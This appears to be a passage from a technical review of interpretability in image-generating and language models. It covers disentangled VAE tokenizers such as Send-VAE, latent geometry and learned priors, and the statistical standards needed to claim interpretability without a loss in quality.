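Page, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Semantic-Disentangled VAE*, attribute good generation to disentanglement. They argue that VA-VAE ties the code too directly to DINOv2's features, which describe the image at a high level, and so mixes up local details such as colour and texture. Their tokenizer, Send-VAE, puts a small trainable network called the mapper between the code and those features. They train it by fine-tuning an existing tokenizer, by default VA-VAE.

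1. Encode an image $x$ as $z$ and mix the code with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, using a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha z.$$

2. Pass $z_t$ through the mapper $h$, which has one transformer layer and a small output network.
3. Compare the result with DINOv2's features $f(x)$ at each of the $N$ positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(1-\cos\big(h(z_t)_n,\,f(x)_n\big)\Big).$$

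4. Add this to the tokenizer's usual losses and update the tokenizer and the mapper together.

The mapper can do part of the translation into DINOv2's features, so the code does not have to resemble them. In tests without noise, gFID was 9.20 with no transformer layer in the mapper, 8.42 with one and 9.47 with two. Page and colleagues suggest that a deeper mapper fits the features by itself and so influences the code less. Adding the noise with the one-layer mapper lowered gFID to 7.57.

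One study measured disentanglement in six autoencoders: SD-VAE, VA-VAE, two versions of Send-VAE, IN-VAE (an ordinary tokenizer trained on ImageNet) and E2E-VAE (trained jointly with a diffusion model). It used linear probes, which predict labelled attributes from a weighted sum of all the numbers in the code. On DeepFashion, a set of labelled clothing photographs, it measured recall as the share of correct attributes that appeared among a probe's five best guesses. The correlation between recall and gFID, an image-quality score where lower is better, was −0.957, so the autoencoders with more readable attributes tended to generate better images.

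They also report probe scores on CelebA for four of the six. The F1 score combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. PSNR measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better.

| Autoencoder | F1, CelebA attributes | gFID | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-VAE | 0.622 | 17.43 | 0.26 | 28.59 |
| VA-VAE | 0.635 | 11.40 | 0.28 | 27.96 |
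| E2E-VAE | 0.644 | 8.96 | 0.28 | 27.63 |
| Send-VAE | 0.665 | 7.57 | 0.31 | 27.62 |

With a larger diffusion model and 800 epochs of training, Send-VAE reached an FID of 1.21 on ImageNet with guidance and 1.75 without, compared with 1.26 and 1.83 for E2E-VAE. After 80 epochs, the gap without guidance was wider (2.88 against 3.46), so much of Send-VAE's benefit seems to be faster learning.

### What the probe measures

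Like $R^2$, a linear probe cannot tell whether each attribute has its own variable. Suppose that a probe predicts smiling from $a\cdot z$, and that someone replaces the code with $z'=Mz$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. A probe with weights $a'=(M^{-1})^{T}a$ gives

$$a'\cdot z'=a^{T}M^{-1}Mz=a\cdot z,$$

which is the same prediction for every image, however thoroughly $M$ mixes the code. Send-VAE's default code has 8,192 numbers, and the probe may use all of them to detect a smile. Page and colleagues therefore measured informativeness, and specifically how much of the information a simple predictor can extract. They report no score for individual variables, such as MIG or TAD.

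The diffusion model's training objective also does not depend on which variable carries which attribute. If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates the numbers at every position in the same way, the Gaussian noise keeps its distribution, and the velocity that the network has to predict becomes $Q(z-\epsilon)$. A network can undo the rotation in its first layer and reapply it in its last, which leaves the squared error unchanged. A rotation that blended hair colour with age would therefore not make the code any harder to generate, although the choice of coordinates might still affect the optimiser slightly.

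Even if we treat the probe scores only as a measure of readability, the correlation is weak evidence that readability improves generation. With six independent models, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.957 would run from about −0.65 to almost −1. These six are not independent, since two are versions of Send-VAE, and the default version starts from VA-VAE.

Other properties changed along with readability. Across the four models in the table, gFID has a correlation of −0.90 with the CelebA probe score and 0.99 with PSNR. Better generation was thus more closely associated with lower pixel accuracy than with more readable attributes, but deliberately blurring a tokenizer's reconstructions would probably not improve the generator.

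Page and colleagues have better evidence that the alignment loss itself helps. Adding it to IN-VAE lowered gFID from 17.43 to 8.25 and raised rFID only from 0.26 to 0.28. However, alignment with DINOv2 could make attributes easier to read and bring the codes of similar images closer together, and either change could explain the better images.

### Changing the geometry but not the information

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, separated these effects more clearly. They started with a finished representation autoencoder, whose code averages features from 23 layers of a frozen encoder, and trained the diffusion model on the output of the decoder's first linear layer instead of on the code. This changes the coordinates and stretches some directions more than others, but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. gFID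 with guidance fell from 1.25 to 1.07. A linear probe could still predict the encoder's final-layer features almost as well as before, so better readability cannot explain the improvement.

Their explanation is that a decoder magnifies errors in some directions more than in others, whereas diffusion training weights all directions equally. Suppose a code has two numbers and the decoder magnifies errors in the first one eightfold. If the diffusion model leaves a squared error of 0.01 in each, the squared error in the image is $64\times0.01+0.01=0.65$. Squared errors of 0.002 and 0.05 have a larger total in the code but produce only 0.18 in the image. Stretching the sensitive direction makes the diffusion model learn it more accurately.

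The benefit depended on guidance. Without it, gFID barely changed for the 23-layer code (3.01 to 2.95) and got slightly worse for a seven-layer version (1.65 to 1.76).

The study of 13 autoencoders by Xu and colleagues also suggests that latent geometry matters for generation. They used VA-VAE's alignment loss to measure how closely each code matched a vision network's features. This measure's correlation with gFID was only 0.09 to 0.17, far below that of interpolated FID. In SD-VAE, the code nearest to a photograph's often belonged to an unrelated image, and a mixture of the two decoded to an invalid picture. In VA-VAE and the representation autoencoder, the nearest code usually came from a similar image, and the mixture looked realistic. *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) likewise found that how well a code separates kinds of content, and how it is organised across positions in the image,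 consistently predicted generation quality.

### A prior that learns how the codes depend on each other

Generation can also improve when the structure is in the prior. Shiohara (2026), in *Empirical Variational Autoencoder*, trained a VAE on sequences of 256 image tokens from an existing tokenizer. Instead of drawing the latent vector for each position independently, Shiohara's model, EVA, predicts the distribution of each vector from the ones before it:

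$$p(z_t\,|\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_t,\hat\sigma_t^2).$$

The decoder also predicts $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ through one additional linear layer. The training penalty measures how far the encoder's output is from this prediction instead of from a fixed bell curve.

A simple case shows how much an independent prior can lose. Suppose that each position has one latent number with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that its correlation with the previous number is 0.9. Drawing the numbers independently costs

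$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9^2)\approx0.83\text{ nats}$$

for each position after the first, or about 212 nats over 256 positions. A prior with mean $0.9z_{t-1}$ and variance 0.19 loses nothing.

On ImageNet, replacing the fixed prior with the learned one lowered FID from 100.27 to 7.68, while rFID stayed about the same (2.49 and 2.42). The two models had nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison is close to matched. Guidance may account for part of the gain, because EVA applies it to the predicted means, which a fixed prior doesn't have. A model that generated each token by diffusion reached an FID of 5.44 but took about 25 times as long per image.

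EVA lets its latent variables depend on each other, like the generator in the earlier example that sampled age and hair colour together. Shiohara found that similar patches of an image tended to have similar latent distributions, but did not test whether any latent variable corresponded to a nameable property.

### Whether a person could interpret this structure

The evidence suggests that generation improves when similar images have nearby codes, points between those codes decode to plausible images, and the diffusion model learns most accurately the directions that most affect the decoder's output. A person may not be able to interpret any single number in such a code. These properties concern distances and directions, so rotating the codes preserves them even if it mixes every attribute across the numbers.

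Codes with readable attributes may still be a useful starting point for interpretable controls. Suppose that probes detect smiling and age from $a_1\cdot z$ and $a_2\cdot z$. If neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ is a multiple of the other, there is an invertible matrix $M$ with $a_1$ and $a_2$ as its first two rows, so the first two entries of $Mz$ are the probes' outputs. The diffusion model can keep working with $z$, while a user edits $Mz$ and the program multiplies the result by $M^{-1}$ before decoding it. If the user makes no edit, this returns the original $z$ and the image doesn't change.

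These controls would inherit the probes' errors, which are substantial (an F1 score of 0.665). The remaining numbers could also contain information about smiling, and changing only the first might produce a code unlike any the decoder was trained on. Page and colleagues did not test such edits, so it is unknown whether moving Send-VAE's code in the direction its probe associates with smiling would make a face smile.

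## What it takes to claim interpretability without a quality penalty

To claim interpretability without a quality penalty, researchers have to show that a model is interpretable to a stated degree and that its output is as good as it would have been without the interpretability constraint. Most such claims lack some of this evidence. Send-VAE produces good images, for example, but Page and colleagues did not test whether anyone can control an image through its latent code, so the images do not yet support such a claim.

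### A fair comparison

The right baseline is the same model trained with the same data and compute but without the interpretability constraint. A different generator is not a valid baseline, because the choice of generator can affect FID far more than the constraint does, as in the *IB-GAN* experiments on CelebA.

A comparison at equal compute should count every stage of training and the effort spent on tuning. Page and colleagues made Send-VAE by training a finished tokenizer for another 80 epochs on ImageNet, the same number as in the diffusion model's shorter run. A closer baseline would be the same tokenizer trained for another 80 epochs without the new alignment loss.

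Both scores must also come from the same trained model and the same data. Otherwise, a paper can combine the interpretability of one model with the image quality of another. In their summary table, Kulkarni and colleagues report a steerability of 47.3 per cent and an FID of 9.52 for their concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE). The steerability comes from a basic GAN at 64 by 64 pixels, and the FID from StyleGAN2 at 256 by 256. The matching steerability for StyleGAN2, given in their detailed results, is 40.3 per cent.

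Testing only one strength of the constraint can hide a penalty. A weak enough constraint changes neither the images nor the code, so the comparison shows no loss. Training at several strengths gives a curve of quality against interpretability. Suppose method A has an FID of 10 at a MIG of 0.3 and 14 at a MIG of 0.5, while method B has FIDs of 11 and 12 at the same levels. A has the better FID at the lower MIG but not at the higher one, so testing only one level would miss the reversal. A no-penalty claim should therefore state the level of interpretability up to which it holds.

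### Chance and selection

Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. Recalculating FID on new images from the same trained model can't replace these runs, because it measures only sampling error.

Choosing the best model by its test score inflates that score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true MIG of 0.35, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.03 (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will then score about 0.41 on average. If the baseline has the same true MIG but only one setting, the new method will appear to lead by about 0.06 on average. Uppal and colleagues chose the best of 500 values of β in this way for their multi-beta VAE. Neighbouring values probably give similar scores, so the inflation may be smaller than it would be with 500 independent attempts.

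Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the setting on separate labelled images and reporting the score on new ones. If the method is supposed to work without labels, they should also choose the setting without labels.

### Edits, people and information that bypasses the code

A claim of interpretability needs more than one score, because Joshi and colleagues found that every score they tested fails in at least one common situation. Scores computed from the encoder cannot detect a decoder that ignores the code. If the claim is about control, the evidence has to include edits and measure both their success and any unwanted changes.

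Image quality should also be measured after edits. For the CB-AE, Kulkarni and colleagues report an FID of 7.66 for the original StyleGAN2, 9.52 when images pass through the bottleneck unedited and 9.65 when a concept is edited there, so almost all of the loss occurred before any edit. Edits found by search, which skip the bottleneck's decoder, had an FID of 7.67 and succeeded 61.7 per cent of the time, though this success rate, called steerability, does not count unwanted changes. This is good evidence that control is possible with little loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about interpretable generation, because images edited by search do not pass through the named concepts.

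A claim about what people can understand or do needs a test with people. The workers who checked the edited faces for smiles confirmed that the edits had worked, but they did not use the controls. Ross and colleagues' image-matching task comes closer to testing whether someone can operate a model.

The evidence should also show how much of the output bypasses the interpretable part. The CB-AE represents its eight named concepts with 16 numbers and everything else with 40 unnamed ones. The decoder could rely heavily on a few of these numbers and ignore the rest, so the counts do not measure influence. A more direct test would swap the unnamed numbers between images and check whether the named concepts stay the same. If the swap often transferred a smile from one image to the other, the concept labelled "smiling" would not fully control smiling.

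### Why "no significant difference" is not "no penalty"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if the two models were equally good. A study with few runs can miss a large penalty, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small. A non-inferiority test instead checks whether the results rule out a loss larger than a tolerated amount.

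Suppose that a baseline has an average FID of 10.0 and the constrained model 10.2. The standard deviation between training runs is 0.3 for both, and the researchers have decided in advance to tolerate a loss of 0.5. With $n$ seeds per model, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the loss is

$$(10.2-10.0)+t\times0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. It is 1.86 for five seeds per model and 1.73 for ten.

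| Seeds per model | Smallest difference that would be significant | Is 0.2 significant? | Upper bound on the loss | Does the no-penalty claim stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | No | 1.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.44 | No | 0.55 | No |
| 10 | 0.28 | No | 0.43 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.12 | Yes | 0.30 | Yes |

The ordinary test would miss even an observed loss of 1.2 FID with two seeds per model, but with 50 it detects the loss of 0.2. The claim still holds in that case because the loss is almost certainly smaller than 0.5. Since the constrained model is slightly worse, the accurate wording would be "a loss of less than 0.5 FID".

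If the true loss in quality is 0.2, a study with ten seeds per model has about a 69 per cent chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take about 18 seeds per model. Training a large generator 36 times is expensive, which helps explain why such tests are rare. Researchers could run the full test on a smaller model and report the large one as a single example.

Researchers have to set the tolerance before they see the results. If they raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 afterwards, the five-seed study would pass. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to build a tolerance into training. Language models pass information between words through attention connections. The researchers trained two finished models further to remove as many of these connections as possible while keeping the prediction error close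 to a fixed target, and most of the connections were removed.

| Model | Connections left | Original loss | Final loss | Target for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.501 | 3.50 |
| OLMo | 0.44% | 2.24 | 2.287 | 2.29 |

Draye and colleagues describe the result as "without sacrificing performance", but loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the increases in loss correspond to a rise in perplexity of about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 5 per cent for OLMo. Many users might accept that in exchange for a much simpler model, and they can judge from the figures in the table. The comparison is with the models before the additional training. The same training without the sparsity penalty might have lowered the original losses, in which case the true drop in quality would be larger.

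### The conditions applied to earlier results

The table applies these conditions to five results from earlier sections, with a separate column for each of the two concept bottlenecks. "Concept layer" is the design Ismail and colleagues train together with the generator. A dash means the condition does not apply.

| Condition | FactorVAE | StyleGAN2 regularisation | Multi-beta VAE | Concept layer | CB-AE | Send-VAE |
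|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline, equal compute | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Both scores from the same model and data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Both scores at several constraint strengths | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Several training runs | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Selection without test labels | Partly | — | No | — | — | Yes |
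| Several interpretability scores, including edits | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Quality of edited outputs | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Account of what bypasses the interpretable part | — | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

FactorVAE does well on the first four conditions, but its main baseline is the beta-VAE, and its measure of quality is reconstruction error. Its results therefore support the claim that it has a smaller reconstruction penalty than the beta-VAE, but they provide little evidence about the quality of generated images.

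StyleGAN2's regularisation has the cleanest baseline because Karras and colleagues switched a single training term on or off, but they compared only one run of each version. If those runs varied as much as in the invented example, the upper bound on the quality loss would be 0.70 FID above the observed difference. On faces, FID improved by 0.04, so the data could not rule out a loss of 0.66. The 0.60 rise in FID on cars could also be due to chance, so both results need the same caution.

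By the same calculation, the concept layer's rise in FID on CelebA, from 9.0 to 9.1, would be consistent with a loss of 0.80. Kulkarni and colleagues also could not reproduce this result with the released code. Their own model, CB-AE, meets more of the conditions on edits than any other model here, but it has a clear penalty of 1.86 FID.

Besides the missing test of edits, Send-VAE's attribute scores come from photographs of faces and clothes, while its FID comes from ImageNet.

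### A full frontier for language models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a full frontier for language models. The team trained models at OpenAI to write Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which should make it easier to trace how the model reaches an answer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

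They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit, the part of the network that a model needs for a simple task.

1. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.
2. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They froze every other component at its average value.
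3. They counted the connections, or nonzero weights, between the remaining components.
4. They took the geometric mean of the 20 counts, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

Holding the task loss constant matters because allowing more mistakes could make a circuit smaller. The search was also retuned for every combination of model and task, with 256 attempts each, so the dense models received the same effort as the sparse ones.

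Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Its circuit for closing quotation marks had nine connections.

Gao and colleagues drew the frontier by plotting circuit size against prediction loss for many models. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the predictions got worse, so the models moved along the frontier. Making the network wider moved the frontier. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider network had smaller circuits and better predictions, because training had more places to put those weights and each neuron needed fewer of them. They could not maintain this interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

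Training on more data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. A constraint could therefore look more effective than it is if the unconstrained model had trained for longer.

The two models in the main comparison had equal quality but did not use equal amounts of computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. With equal computation, the sparse model would predict much less well. The study therefore supports a claim of better interpretability at the same quality only when the sparse model is given far more computation.

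### Whether small circuits are the right measure

In the same study, Gao and colleagues also tested how well the circuits still worked when each component could only be on or off, since such components are easier to explain. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this measure, although the results were noisy. A paper that reported only one of the two measures could reach opposite conclusions about sparsity, depending on which it chose.

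Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with weaker results on the third. But the search could also find circuits for abilities the model did not have. One test used a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A similar task that made sense took about ten components.

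In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, though the full model still got 81 per cent of those sentences right. Those circuits were small and accurate on the original task, but they did not work the way the model did.

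Drori set unused components to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it also made the circuits less faithful. The criticism therefore applies less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used averages. Gao and colleagues also correctly predicted from one circuit that the full model would make mistakes on very long lists, which suggests that this circuit reflects part of how the model works. Drori's evidence is against the search method and doesn't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

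In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short descriptions of those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a description had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the description applied also had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent.

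The table compares Drori's sparse model with a dense model of the same architecture by the percentage of nonzero weights with a description that passed.

| Text used for the test | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| The text used to choose the description | 21.4 | 13.2 |
| One new sample of text | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| Ten new samples, with a stricter test of reliability | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The sparse model was more interpretable than the dense model in every row, which supports the result of Gao and colleagues with a measure that does not depend on their search. In the first row, choosing and testing a description on the same text made the dense model look almost nine times as interpretable as it did in the strictest test. On that test, only 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable description.
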